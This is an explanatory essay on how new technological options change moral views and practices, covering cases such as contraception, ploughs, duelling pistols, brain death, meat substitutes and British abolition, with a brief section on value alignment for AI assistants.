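# How changes in people's options change moral views, and what this means for AI

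## What it means for options to shape morality

Some changes in moral views follow changes in what people are able to do. A drug makes pregnancy avoidable, or a machine takes over work that used to need many people, and a generation later many people think differently about sex or about who should work for whom. Philosophers of technology call a change in moral views or practices "techno-moral change" when a technology contributes to it. Historians, sociologists and economists have studied the same thing under other names, and they disagree about how much of moral history it explains.

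### Options, views, practices and norms

A person's option set is the actions open to her, together with the benefits and drawbacks of each. If a commuter can walk or drive to work, a new bus line enlarges her option set. A parking charge also changes the set, because it makes driving more expensive. The benefits and drawbacks need not be financial. In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, a study of four episodes of moral change, Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022) count anything a person values as a payoff, from income to reputation to the welfare of animals. One person's new option can also take an option away from someone else. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) mention the alcohol interlock, a device that stops a drunk driver from starting a car. Courts gain the option of ordering its installation, which removes the driver's option of driving that car drunk.

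A moral view is a belief about what is good, right, permitted or forbidden, such as the belief that reading a partner's messages is wrong. A practice is what people do, whether or not they approve of it. Many people, for example, buy chicken even though they think farmed chickens are treated cruelly. A norm is a shared rule that people follow partly because others expect them to and punish those who don't, as when people in a queue turn on someone who pushes in.

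People's views, their practices and the norms they follow can differ. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) draws on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri for an extreme case, in which everyone in a group follows a rule that everyone privately dislikes, because each person thinks the others approve of it and will punish anyone who breaks it. In Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, surveys found low support for female genital cutting although the practice was widespread. In Yemen, support was higher than prevalence, at 41 percent compared with 22.6 percent. So the end of a practice does not by itself show what people thought of it, and a norm may collapse without anyone changing their mind about the practice, simply because people start telling each other what they think.

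### What people believe to be right, and what is right

Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, recalls a time when a good host offered guests a cigarette. Today a guest might object that smoking could kill him. Moral views about offering cigarettes have clearly changed, but it does not follow that right and wrong have changed. One could say that hosts always had a duty not to harm their guests, and that they learned from X-rays and statistics what this duty required.

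Danaher and Sætra leave that question alone. Their subject is how people understand the good and the right and how they act on that understanding, and they pass no judgment on whether moral truth itself varies. Van de Poel likewise separates explaining a change from judging it. Someone who accepts the whole causal story may still call the change progress, or decline, or morally neutral, or may think that nobody yet knows enough to tell. (Whether a belief's origin can discredit it is a separate dispute.)

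New options can change people's duties as well as their beliefs. People have a duty to do something only if they can do it. In Swierstra's example, a man who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to someone who is drowning. Once he learns to swim, or a boat turns up, he may have a duty to go out and help, though his principles have not changed. Some apparent changes of moral view are probably cases of people applying an old principle to a larger set of options.

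### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that options determine moral views, so two societies with the same options would arrive at the same morality, whatever their religions or preachers. To support this, someone would have to show that societies with different histories converge when they have the same options, and that views don't change while options stay the same. Swierstra observes that more than forty years after the contraceptive pill came to the Netherlands, many Dutch citizens still lived by the sexual morality of the 1950s, and that others had rejected that morality long before the pill existed. A defender can fairly reply that the claim is about a society's prevailing view and allows for exceptions, but still has to explain why some people who had the pill kept the older morality. Hopster and colleagues reject the idea that a society's technology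 determines its norms, and Danaher and Sætra do not assume that technology is decisive.

A more modest claim is that options make some moral views easier to hold and act on. When stopping a practice would require too great a sacrifice, people may keep it up despite disapproving of it, or avoid asking whether it is wrong. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants, whom Hopster and colleagues follow on this point, argues that campaigns against an entrenched institution gain force once critics can point to an available alternative that would not leave people much worse off. If this is right, condemnation of the old practice should grow after it becomes easier to give up, mostly among those for whom giving it up was hard, and it should weaken if giving it up becomes harder again.

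Meat is an unresolved case. In a 2015 survey that Hopster and colleagues cite, nearly a third of Americans thought animals should have the same rights as people, yet meat production in Europe and North America has climbed steadily since the 1960s. Suppose cheap meat grown from cells became available, and many people who had never thought about slaughter then came to find it wrong. That would be good evidence that the lack of an affordable alternative had kept them from making that judgment. If they merely switched products, it would show only that options change practice.

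Options may also select among views that already exist. Swierstra pictures morality as a force field in which conflicting norms compete, and a technology can change which of them prevail. This can happen without anyone changing their mind. People who held a marginal view are no longer penalized for it, begin to voice it and raise their children in it. To establish selection, a historian has to find the view on record before the option arrived and then show that the share of people holding it grew. Surveys that follow the same people for years are useful because they show whether individuals changed their minds or the makeup of the population changed. The Dutch case fits fairly well. Van de Poel reports that private values had begun to shift by the time the pill arrived, around 1963, although the public norm had not. But selection cannot fully explain a view that is new. Danaher and Sætra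 discuss brain death, a notion that doctors and ethicists had little need for until mechanical ventilators could keep a body going after the brain had stopped working.

A record of moral views before and after a change in people's options cannot show whether those views would have changed anyway. Attitudes that loosened after a new device reached a country might have loosened without it, because people had grown richer or had stopped going to church. Where possible, one can compare the country with a similar society whose options did not change over the same years. If attitudes loosened as much there, the device explains little of the change.

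No two societies match perfectly, so researchers adjust for the differences they can measure. Hopster and colleagues describe a study that does this, by the economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn. Some farming peoples broke the soil with hoes and digging sticks, and men and women shared this work fairly evenly. Others used the plough, which requires upper-body strength and is hard to combine with childcare, and men came to do most of their field work. Societies whose ancestors used the plough have less equal gender norms today, with fewer women in the labor force, company ownership and parliament. The difference remains after adjusting for factors such as income per head, religion, family structure and inheritance rules. It is also small, which is evidence against the view that people's options determine their morality.

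The comparison alone can't rule out that peoples who already kept women at home were more likely to adopt the plough. The economists therefore used the land's suitability for ploughing, which views about women could not have changed, as further evidence that the plough was the cause. But such land might have affected gender roles in some other way. Nobody knows what gender norms were like before the plough, as Hopster and colleagues concede, so the study can show that two groups of societies diverged but not what norms either group started with.

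### From a new option to a new norm

A correlation of this sort still needs an explanation. Van de Poel, following the sociologist Raymond Boudon, argues that a good explanation should address a particular change, such as the loosening of sexual morality in the Netherlands after the pill, because there are no general laws of value change and no single cause behind every case. It should explain the change through what individuals did, since a device or a class structure cannot act. It should also show why their actions made sense from their point of view.

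Before the pill, for example, Dutch family doctors were reluctant to prescribe contraceptives, which were unreliable, because they feared adding to the number of abortions. The pill was reliable, so the same concern gave them a reason to prescribe it. They changed what they did without changing their values. In van de Poel's kind of explanation, new conditions change individual choices like these, which together produce a social pattern that perhaps nobody intended.

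Options can shape morality in five steps: a new option appears, it makes other choices easier or harder, people change what they do, they come to justify the new practice, and they pass it on to the young. Danaher and Sætra, who sort the ways technology changes morality into six mechanisms, give an everyday example. When telephones had wires, nobody could phone a person who was out, and she needed no excuse for being unreachable. The mobile phone let people answer from anywhere. Being unreachable then looked like a choice and called for an explanation, so people began carrying their phones and answering promptly. One can imagine that they then come to think a considerate friend or a committed employee replies, and that children whose parents ring them on the way home from school grow up with that rule and know no other.

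A habit becomes a moral view when people justify it, and they argue over the justification. For example, people with the same phones disagree about whether workers should have to answer emails outside office hours. Some now add a line to their emails saying they don't expect a reply outside those hours, and some countries have banned managers from demanding one.

A new option can also leave a moral norm in place. Swierstra describes a capsule of artificial blood, sold in parts of Asia and the Middle East, that lets a bride simulate virginity. The capsule lowers the penalty for sex before marriage, but it may also prolong the norm against it by sparing everyone an open confrontation. Sometimes the wish for moral change comes first and helps create the new option. Hopster and colleagues note that campaigners who already wanted a different sexual morality helped pay for the research behind the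 pill.

People can keep passing on a norm long after the conditions that produced it have gone. Children tend to imitate adults they consider similar to themselves, so a division of labor that began because ploughs were heavy may outlast ploughing. Scholars disagree about how much moral change requires a new generation. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart held that people form their values before adulthood and change them little afterwards. Van de Poel, however, cites studies in which adults' values shifted after migration, a financial crisis or a terrorist attack.

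### Early versions of the idea

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle remarked in *Politics* that if shuttles wove and plectra played the lyre by themselves, master craftsmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves. He was explaining what a slave is for, a living tool among lifeless ones, not predicting that machines would end slavery. He tied the need for slaves to the tools available, but not the rightness of slavery, and went on to argue that some people are slaves by nature and that slavery is expedient and right for them. He also reported that some people called slavery contrary to nature and therefore unjust, even though they too lacked tools that worked by themselves. Their disagreement is hard to reconcile with the view that options determine moral views, but it is consistent with the view that options select among them.

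The classic statement of the bold version comes from Marx's 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*. He wrote that the way people produce their material life "conditions" their social, political and intellectual life, and that their social existence "determines" their consciousness. "Determines" is the stronger verb, at least in English translation, so a reader can find a moderate or a strict doctrine in the passage depending on which verb she emphasizes. Marx added that when the economic foundation changes, the legal and political order built on it changes "sooner or later", which sets no date by which the prediction would have failed. He came closer to the idea that people take on moral demands when they are able to meet them in another passage of the preface, where he wrote that humanity sets itself only tasks it can solve, because a problem arises only when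 the material conditions for solving it exist or are forming.

In the 1920s, the American sociologist William F. Ogburn tried to measure this delay, which he called cultural lag. He argued that in modern societies material conditions usually change first, and the customs, laws and beliefs by which people adjust to them change later, though he allowed that customs sometimes lead. American settlers, for example, had more forest than they needed and felled it freely. Their descendants kept felling it after population and industry had grown and the forests had shrunk. A conservation movement got going only in the first decade of the twentieth century, which Ogburn reckoned was at least a quarter of a century late. The weakness in his method is that, although a law is easy to date, the start of a lag depends on a judgment about when people should have changed their ways. Critics faulted the concept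 as subjective. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how the idea survived this criticism, attributes its appeal to a mixture of social criticism and an image of objective measurement.

### The question for AI

Artificial intelligence adds a complication because developers try to make it follow human values, and using it may change those values. Alignment means making an AI system act on the intentions or values of the people it serves. If a traveler asks an assistant for a cheap flight and it books one with an overnight layover to save four dollars, it is poorly aligned. Even a well-aligned assistant changes its user's options. It makes some things easy, such as writing a letter of condolence or finding arguments for what she already thinks, and this may in time alter what she values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026),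 a paper from Google DeepMind, treats values as neither fixed nor universal. It describes how users steer their assistants and how assistants may shift their users' opinions. An assistant that holds to the values it first found could keep people attached to them after conditions have changed. If it adapts to every change, it may be adapting to changes it helped to cause. Developers therefore have to decide which values a system should follow when using it helps to form those values.

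## How a new option changes a moral judgment

A new option changes a moral view only if people notice it and then reason or behave differently. Danaher and Sætra describe six mechanisms through which a technology can cause such a change. It may add options, make existing ones easier or harder to choose, bring people into new relationships, change what they expect of one another, shift power between them, or change how they perceive a situation.

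### Added options and changed costs

An added option often raises a question that nobody had to answer before. A government with nuclear weapons has to decide whether using them is ever permissible, given that the harm could reach far beyond any battlefield. In other cases the new option removes a dilemma. Someone invited to a birthday party and a retirement dinner on the same evening once had to disappoint one of her friends, but with a car she can go to both. She may then promise to attend both, which would oblige her to make two visits instead of one.

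Like the alcohol interlock, software that blocks websites gives one person an option by taking one away from another. An employer can use it to keep staff off the internet, and the staff can then no longer read the news at their desks. Even when a worker installs it herself, the option she gains in the morning to block websites removes her option to visit them in the afternoon. Danaher and Sætra think technology usually increases a society's options overall. But who gains and who loses options probably matters more for moral change than the total, since the employer and the staff are unlikely to agree about what a fair workplace allows.

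Technology can also make an option easier or harder to take without adding or removing it. Most people hesitate to insult a stranger to his face, because it is unpleasant and he may retaliate. Online they can do it anonymously, and the norm of politeness has weakened. Camera phones can strengthen a norm by making it harder to break in secret. A girl in a strict religious community might once have broken its rules among friends without her parents finding out. Now anyone present can film her and share the video, so she has more reason to conform.

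Knowing that something has become harder or easier to get is not enough to predict which way people's values will move. For example, convincing fake videos make the truth harder to establish. Danaher and Sætra suggest that people may then either settle for something easier to get, such as reassurance or a sense of belonging, or prize the truth more because it is rare. People also don't respond to drawbacks they don't know about. Travelers who saw nothing wrong with several long flights a year may come to condemn the habit as they learn what it does to the climate, even though neither the flights nor their options have changed.

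### Relationships and perception

When faster transport and communication put people in touch with strangers, they have to work out what they owe those strangers. Working together also creates expectations. The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that spears made it possible to hunt large animals in teams, with some hunters driving the animal into the open and others throwing spears. Each hunter had a task the others relied on, and they could blame him if he failed.

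Danaher and Sætra illustrate a shift in power with the sociologist Stephen Barley's study of American car dealers. Customers in a showroom could not easily compare prices or leave, and salespeople often lied to them. When sales moved to the phone and the internet, customers could check other dealers or hang up, and salespeople became more honest. This finding is about conduct, and the salespeople may have thought about lying as they did before but lied less because it no longer helped them sell cars.

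Perception is the hardest of these influences to predict. Ultrasound lets expectant parents see a fetus as a separate being, and doctors can use it to look for signs of disease. According to the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, a person who already thinks the fetus deserves protection will probably see the image as confirmation. Someone who does not think so may see a patient whose suffering can be prevented, if necessary by abortion.

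The six mechanisms describe how a person's situation changes, but not how that change leads her to a different judgment. She may lose an excuse, come to see an old practice as needless, justify what she has started to do, or meet a case that her concepts do not cover.

### Losing an excuse

Suppose a man's brother has a weak heart and lives alone. If the brother's heart starts to beat irregularly one night, the man does nothing wrong by sleeping through it, because he could not have known. Then the brother gets a monitor that alerts the man through his phone. Danaher and Sætra say that such information arguably creates a duty to step in, and a man who silences the alert will have to explain himself. Like the man in Swierstra's example who learns to swim, he acquires a duty without changing his principles.

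A new power removes an excuse only if the power is not too burdensome to use. If the monitor went off forty times a night, the man could fairly reply that nobody can live like that. The evidence here is everyday examples, which show that losing an excuse can create a duty but not how often it does.

### Making an old practice look needless

People often defend a harmful practice by saying there is no other way. A cheap alternative removes that defense, which is why Pleasants thinks campaigners need to be able to point to one. For people who already disapproved of the practice, the alternative changes only what they do. For others, it can change their moral judgment. Hopster and colleagues suggest that these people may have seen nothing wrong with the practice because they profited from it or thought it was inevitable.

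The end of duelling in Britain looks at first like a case where a new option changed a moral judgment. A gentleman accused of theft or lying could defend his honor by challenging his accuser to a duel. Many people argued that this was wrong, but gentlemen kept duelling until the custom died out around the mid-nineteenth century. The historian Robert Shoemaker thinks one reason it died out was that a man could by then protect his reputation in court or with a statement in a newspaper.

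Hopster and colleagues favor a different explanation, which builds on the work of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. For most of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries, duellists fought with swords, and few men outside the aristocracy owned one or had learned to fence. During the eighteenth century duellists switched to pistols, which took less skill and were easier to get. Businessmen and tradesmen could then fight duels too. Once they did, a duel no longer marked a man as a gentleman, and aristocrats lost their reason to fight one. On this account, pistols undermined duelling by opening it to more people, not by providing a substitute for it.

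Pistols also made duelling safer, at least under the rules that developed for their use. Early pistols often missed, and as they improved, duellists stood further apart and frowned on sights and rifled barrels. A man could prove his courage by facing his opponent's shot and then firing into the air. Since few gentlemen carried pistols, someone had to fetch them, which gave friends time to intervene. Duelling did not flourish as a result, so making a practice safer does not always help it survive.

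Shoemaker's own figures fit poorly with the theory that the middle class ruined the duel. In London, the vast majority of duellists were gentlemen in both 1660–1724 and 1775–1800, although the share of other men rose. A few tradesmen may have been enough to spoil the duel's reputation, but the figures can't show that they did. Shoemaker also thinks that ideas of honor had shifted toward gentleness and self-control. If so, part of the moral change had causes other than the pistol.

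Hopster and colleagues conclude from their cases that a technology can unsettle a norm, as they think pistols did, or help keep one in place for centuries, as they think the plough did. Antibiotics and vaccines made factory farming possible, while the makers of meat substitutes hope to make it unnecessary. People on opposite sides of a dispute can also use the same technology. Farms use cameras to keep intruders out, and activists use them to film how the animals live.

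Vegetarian diets have long been available, but most people have not adopted one. Many meat eaters say the taste and texture of meat substitutes disappoint them. Investors and campaigners have concluded that plant-based meat will replace ordinary meat once it matches it on price, taste and convenience. Rethink Priorities' *Price-, taste-, and convenience-competitive plant-based meat would not currently replace meat* argues against this.

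### Justifying what one does

Someone who is fond of animals and eats them has a conflict to resolve. Psychologists call the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs cognitive dissonance. She can get rid of it by giving up meat, or by deciding that farm animals do not suffer much. Hestermann, Le Yaouanq and Treich (2019), in *An economic model of the meat paradox*, treat the choice of what to believe as an economic decision. Their consumer first settles on a belief about how much harm farming does, and then chooses an amount of meat, c, to maximize

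U(c) − pc − ωxc

Here U(c) is her enjoyment of the meat, p is its price, x is the harm she believes farming does and ω is how strongly she feels guilt. When she forms her belief, she gives weight k to accuracy and 1 − k to her own comfort. If she raises her estimate of the harm by a small amount ε, she loses (1 − k)ωcε in comfort, where c is now the amount of meat she expects to eat. This loss is proportional to c, so a woman who eats meat ten times a week loses five times as much from the same increase as a woman with the same k and ω who eats it twice.

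If she expects to eat a good substitute in place of some of her meat, c falls, and it becomes less painful to admit that animals suffer. A substitute she would never buy should make no difference.

Some survey evidence fits the model. *Ignorance of Food-Animal Minds*, a study of adults and students in Britain and the United States, found that people more committed to eating meat were also more motivated to avoid information about the minds of the animals they eat. The causation could run the other way, since a person who never thinks about animal minds will find it easier to stay committed to eating meat.

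The same motive can also lead people to approve of a new practice. A father who starts checking his daughter's location because his phone makes it easy may come to believe that any responsible parent would do the same.

### Experiments with meat substitutes

In *The Impact of New Products on Ethical Beliefs* (2024), Freitas-Groff, Macdonald and Vivalt tested whether a substitute makes people more critical of meat. They recruited a representative sample of 6,000 Americans and had each read about a meatball. The meatball was made of cultured meat, grown from animal cells without slaughter, for 80 percent of participants, plant-based for 10 percent, and ordinary meat for the remaining 10 percent. Half of the cultured-meat group also read comments from earlier participants who called the product disgusting and unnatural. Nearly everyone then watched a 90-second undercover film of a large pig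 farm. Afterwards they answered moral questions, made real choices between vouchers for ordinary and plant-based meat, and decided how much of a possible $20 bonus to give to a charity for farm animals.

Reading about cultured meat made people less critical of ordinary meat. Their agreement that vegetarian food is morally preferable was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale than that of people who read about an ordinary meatball. Reading about plant-based meat had no significant effect on this belief (−0.08 points), and neither product significantly changed donations. A month later 81 percent of the participants answered again, and the effects on moral beliefs largely remained. Two further experiments, with 5,175 people recruited online, gave similar results.

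This is the opposite of what the model predicts, and Freitas-Groff and colleagues suspect a backlash. Nearly 40 percent of those who read about cultured meat had no interest in it at all, yet most said they would eat it. They may therefore have expected it to replace the meat they liked and defended that meat in response. People already know that veggie burgers have not replaced beef, which might be why the plant-based meatball provoked no such reaction.

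The researchers also argue that cultured meat would have the predicted effect on people who liked it, but their evidence on moral judgment is thin. Participants who didn't see the hostile comments liked the product better and believed somewhat more strongly that farming harms animals. However, when the researchers estimated how a reader who liked the product would answer the question about vegetarian food, they got a rise of 0.18 points with a standard error of 0.47, which is compatible with a large effect in either direction. The results were clearer for what people would buy and how much meat they expected to eat.

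Harris (2020), in *The Effects of Animal-Free Food Technology Awareness on Animal Farming Opposition*, found a similar result with a different test. He had 1,502 Americans each read one of four short articles, on cultured meat, on plant-based products that closely imitate meat, on simpler plant foods, or on using phone data to prevent traffic jams. He then measured their opposition to animal farming with five questions, including whether they supported banning slaughterhouses and whether they would join a demonstration. Opposition was 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale among people who had read about cultured meat or the close imitations. The article on simpler plant foods made no difference compared with the one on traffic.

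The articles had no significant effect on how much weight readers gave to animals' interests, their beliefs about animal minds, or their discomfort with how the food industry uses animals. So Harris's readers may have become less willing to fight animal farming without thinking any better of it. One reason may be that they expected technology to solve the problem without them. His result for imitation meat conflicts with the null result for the plant-based meatball, possibly because the questions were different.

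The economists Romain Espinosa and Nicolas Treich ran an experiment in France, cited by Freitas-Groff and colleagues, in which students who learned of a substitute for foie gras made fewer arguments in favor of meat. Many people already feel uneasy about foie gras, which could make them more willing to accept a substitute for it than a substitute for a meatball. People's existing moral views also affect how they respond to cultured meat. The University of Edinburgh's *Morals are key to views on lab-grown meat* reports that people who care more about purity are less likely to think cultured meat is good, while concern about harm has no consistent link with approval, so the people who care most about harm won't necessarily support a substitute designed to reduce it.

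These experiments measured what people thought after hearing about a product, not after a cheap substitute had become part of their diet. The American results suggest that just hearing about the product can make people less critical of the old practice. People who had eaten the substitute for ten years might judge differently, but testing that would require a study of actual consumers.

### Ventilators and the definition of death

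Until the mid-twentieth century, doctors rarely had to decide which organ's failure amounts to death, because when the brain stopped working, breathing stopped too, and the heart stopped soon after. The mechanical ventilator, which came into use in the early 1950s, pumps air into the lungs, so the heart can go on beating in a patient whose brain shows no activity. Doctors could look for brain activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical signals that dated from the 1930s.

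*Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) describes the uncertainty that followed. Doctors did not know whether to keep ventilating a patient who seemed certain never to wake, or what a flat EEG meant. After the first successful kidney transplant in 1954, surgeons also wanted to know whether they could take organs from such a patient. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher said doctors had no language to describe the comatose patients he saw in 1955.

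In 1957 anesthesiologists took the problem to Pope Pius XII, who answered that defining death was up to doctors. One American newspaper concluded from his speech that doctors had the right to do everything possible to keep a dying patient alive, while another concluded that they could withdraw artificial treatment. At a 1966 Ciba Foundation symposium, transplant surgeons and experts from other fields could not agree on whether to redefine death. Some warned against redefining it merely to make transplants easier.

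Two years later a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed criteria that most doctors soon accepted. Its chairman, Henry Beecher, wanted to know how to treat hopeless patients, while the neurologist Robert Schwab had been interested since the 1940s in what an EEG could show about the moment of death. The members debated whether to define irreversible coma, brain death or death itself. Some also wanted criteria that would not hold back transplantation, but the committee was careful not to give that as its motive. Critics have since accused it of caring too much about the organ supply and thinking too little about what death is.

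The moral judgment changed because the definition of death changed. Surgeons still held that they must not remove a donor's organs until the donor was dead, but more patients now counted as dead, including some whose hearts were beating and whom an earlier surgeon would have called alive. Even with the ventilator, doctors could have kept the old definition and decided that they may switch off the machine for a living patient with no hope of recovery. That would have dealt with Beecher's concern but left the surgeons without a source of organs.

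### Concepts that carry the change

Danaher and Sætra list the ventilator as an example of an added option. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, reply that this is correct but incomplete. The ventilator let doctors keep a body functioning, and the concept of brain death then determined what doctors thought they were permitted to do with that body. Hopster and colleagues call this conceptual mediation. A technology first changes people's choices, relationships or perceptions, and concepts such as death, consent or privacy then connect that change to particular duties and rights.

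The reply distinguishes three versions of the claim. On the weak version, concepts often play this part but need not. For example, people may start expecting quick replies to their messages without applying a moral concept. On the moderate version, this shift counts as a moral change only once people apply such a concept, for instance by speaking of a duty to respond. On the strong version, the concept itself has to change, as the concept of ownership might if people came to own things in virtual worlds. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink find the moderate version plausible, but it is true partly by definition, since it excludes any change of behavior that people have not yet put into moral terms. The weak version is easier to test, and the case of brain death supports it well.

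A society does not always need a new concept to change its moral judgments. In vitro fertilization, which led to its first birth in 1978, helped infertile couples, and later same-sex couples and single people, to have children. Its supporters defended these uses by appealing to reproductive autonomy, an idea already familiar from disputes over abortion and contraception. Old concepts can also hinder change. For example, someone who insists that only human beings can have moral rights can reject rights for robots on that ground.

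*Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster et al., 2023) distinguishes gaps between concepts from overlaps. Fisher's patients seem to fit both descriptions. Doctors had no word for their condition, which suggests a gap, and the patients were alive by the heartbeat test but arguably dead by the EEG test, which suggests an overlap.

### The uncertainty before a settled view

More than ten years passed between the first of these patients and the Harvard criteria. Nickel and colleagues think that such periods explain why some technologies cause moral upheaval and others do not. They argue that the upheavals are distinctive because people do not know which values apply or how to apply them, and look for an answer that others can share. In Swierstra's account, a technology disturbs people's moral routines, and a new routine may form. But Nickel and colleagues argue that people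 can change their routines calmly, as they do when they move from the country to the city, and that a technology nobody has used yet, such as a chip for choosing a child's traits, can still alarm them.

Whether people are uncertain about a new technology, and what they are uncertain about, depends on their relation to it. When home pregnancy tests arrived in the late 1970s, some couples were delighted to know before their doctor did. Doctors worried that women would misread the tests, and one had written to a medical journal in 1976 to demand legal limits on these "potentially dangerous kits." Magazines and health officials linked the tests' users with promiscuity, so many women went to another town to buy one. The people who had to decide whether to use a technology were generally the ones who puzzled over it, while those further away tended to hold fixed views.

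Nickel and colleagues claim that there is a moment of uncertainty whenever a technology disrupts moral behavior. Their evidence is too narrow to support such a general claim. They studied three medical technologies (the third was the contraceptive pill), chose them partly because good records existed, and picked cases that others had already called revolutions. They also suggest that social media may be an exception, because it may divide people into groups that don't share values or even facts, and that attack one another without ever going through a period of shared doubt.

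## Slavery: profit, alternatives and conviction

British ships took about three million captives from the African coast between 1698 and 1807, according to an estimate by the historian David Richardson, reported in Behrendt (1997). Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it voted to free the people still enslaved in Britain's Caribbean colonies. Britain was also the first country to industrialize, so historians have long asked whether industrialization turned people against slavery. The American South is a useful comparison because the cotton gin made slavery more lucrative there, and white Southerners came to defend it more boldly.

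### Williams's two claims

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, gave the classic economic explanation of British abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). Earlier historians had credited Christian reformers. Williams argued that profits from the slave trade and the plantations supplied much of the capital for British industry, and that industry, once it had grown, no longer needed slavery. The sugar planters depended on laws that protected them from foreign competition and made sugar more expensive in Britain than on the Continent. Williams thought that after the American colonies broke away, the planters sank into debt on exhausted soil and grew more sugar than the protected market could absorb. He admired the abolitionists as propagandists, but he wrote that "overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition" and that overproduction in 1833 demanded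 emancipation.

The first claim has not held up well in its strict form. *Slavery and British Industrialisation* credits the economic historians David Eltis and Stanley Engerman with refuting the idea that Britain could not have industrialized without slavery. They estimated the value each industry added in 1805, which is the value of its output minus the cost of the materials it bought. Daunton (2023) gives the figures as £5.4 million for West Indian sugar, £7.6 million for sheep farming, £10.5 million for cotton textiles and £14.7 million for iron. But plantation societies also bought British goods. Wright (2020), in *Tawney Lecture 2019*, finds that slave economies were the main market for British cotton goods in the eighteenth century, and he accepts Williams's first claim in that broader sense.

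The second claim matters more for the history of morals. If Williams was right, Britain gave up a cruel practice when it stopped being useful, and the moral campaign made little difference.

### What Britain gave up in 1807

The American historian Seymour Drescher attacked the second claim in *Econocide* (1977), using the kind of trade statistics that Williams had relied on. The value of trade between Britain and its West Indian colonies rose sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The colonies' share of British overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century and began its long decline well after Parliament had banned the import of enslaved Africans. Drescher therefore thought that abolition had caused the sugar colonies' decline, and he chose his title to suggest economic suicide.

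In The New York Review of Books, the historian David Brion Davis discusses later books by Drescher and Eltis and describes what Britain was giving up. At the start of the nineteenth century, its colonies grew over half the sugar that the North Atlantic nations consumed, and Jamaica exported five times as much coffee as Cuba and Rio de Janeiro combined. Britain had also recently acquired Trinidad and Demerara, where planters needed workers for rich land that nobody had yet planted. On most sugar islands, more enslaved people died than were born, so the workforce shrank without new captives. Between 1807 and 1834, it fell by 10.8 percent in Jamaica and 25.3 percent in the new sugar colonies.

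By 1807, the British slave trade was already past its peak in the number of captives carried. Daunton points out that British ships carried the most captives in 1751–75, when they took 832,047 people, or 43 percent of all captives shipped across the Atlantic in that period. This is compatible with Drescher's argument, since he measured the value of the colonies' commerce and not the number of captives, and the American war disrupted shipping in the years that followed.

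Two years before Drescher, the British historian Roger Anstey reached a similar conclusion in *The Atlantic Slave Trade and British Abolition*. He calculated that slave traders made a little under 10 percent a year, too little to have financed the Industrial Revolution but enough to keep merchants in the business. He explained abolition by evangelical religion and clever tactics. In 1806, during the war with Napoleon, the abolitionists backed a bill that stopped British merchants from supplying slaves to foreign and newly conquered colonies. A member of Parliament who did not care about Africans could vote for it to hurt Britain's rivals. The act ended a large part of the trade, and Parliament passed a general ban the next year. If Anstey is right, national interest helped pass a measure that the abolitionists wanted for moral reasons.

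### Falling prices and new markets

*Econocide* persuaded most historians but not all. Ryden (2001), in *Does Decline Make Sense?*, argues that both sides had used the wrong prices. They used London sugar prices, which included freight and insurance. Those costs rose steeply in wartime, so the London price could go up while the planter got less. Ryden collected prices from sales in Jamaica, mostly in the parish of Westmoreland, where managers had to report the crops of absent owners. After adjusting for inflation, he found that the price fell by more than 40 percent between 1795 and 1807. Better farming might explain a slow decline over several decades but not such a fast one. He accepts that British trade with the West Indies was at its peak in 1807, which is compatible with his finding if planters were shipping more sugar and earning less on each barrel.

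Low prices could have made Parliament more willing to stop adding workers to an industry that already produced too much. The House of Commons had rejected a ban in 1791, and the planters' changed fortunes might help explain why Parliament passed one in 1807. But the first great wave of petitions against the trade came in 1787 and 1788, well before the steep fall in prices began. Ryden's evidence is therefore much more relevant to when the law passed than to why people thought the trade was wrong.

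Wright defends a milder version of Williams's second claim. He argues that after 1815 British manufacturers found customers all over the world and long-distance trade became cheaper and safer, so they no longer needed captive colonial buyers or slavery. Wright does not think that industrialists noticed this and then promoted the antislavery campaigns. He concludes that slavery was still very profitable for slaveholders but no longer seemed essential to the economy as a whole.

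This version fits the act of 1833 better than that of 1807, because the new markets came mostly after 1807. Even on this version, Britain still needed cotton, and enslaved people grew nearly all of it until the American Civil War. Eltis emphasizes that slavery in the Americas was most important economically after Britain had turned against it. Wright replies that industry needed cheap cotton but not slavery, since free farmers could grow cheap cotton on small plots. The strongest evidence for this is that after the Civil War, white farmers in the Southern Piedmont took up cotton, and by the 1880s the price in Liverpool was back to its prewar level.

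### Petitions, churches and the American war

Drescher claims that two-thirds of Manchester's eligible men signed the town's petition against the slave trade in December 1787. The town's cotton mills depended on a crop that enslaved people grew. In 1833 almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation. One of the petitions carried the signatures of 187,000 women, none of whom could vote. More than 250 people signed for immediate emancipation for every one who signed against it. Most signers probably had little to gain from freeing people in Jamaica, but most also had little to lose.

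Davis thinks Drescher shows how large the movement was without explaining why this cause, among dozens of competing reforms, attracted so many people. He finds part of an answer in Eltis's work. In the seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, employers and writers in Britain worried that the poor would not work unless hunger or the law forced them to. The philosophers George Berkeley and Francis Hutcheson proposed enslaving beggars. By the late eighteenth century, workers wanted goods such as sugar, tobacco and cotton clothes, many of which enslaved people produced, and would work harder for wages to buy them. Wages thus gave employers an alternative to coercion, which could have made coercion look needless as well as cruel.

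Many educated people also believed that free workers would be cheaper. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that slaves' work "is in the end the dearest of any," as Econlib quotes him in its entry on American slavery. This proved wrong for sugar. After Britain ended a transitional system of forced apprenticeship in 1838, many freed people refused to work under plantation discipline, and planters brought in indentured laborers from India. Pleasants's argument that campaigns need an available alternative may still apply if campaigners only had to believe they had one. But the argument is then harder to test, because historians have to find out which alternatives people thought they had.

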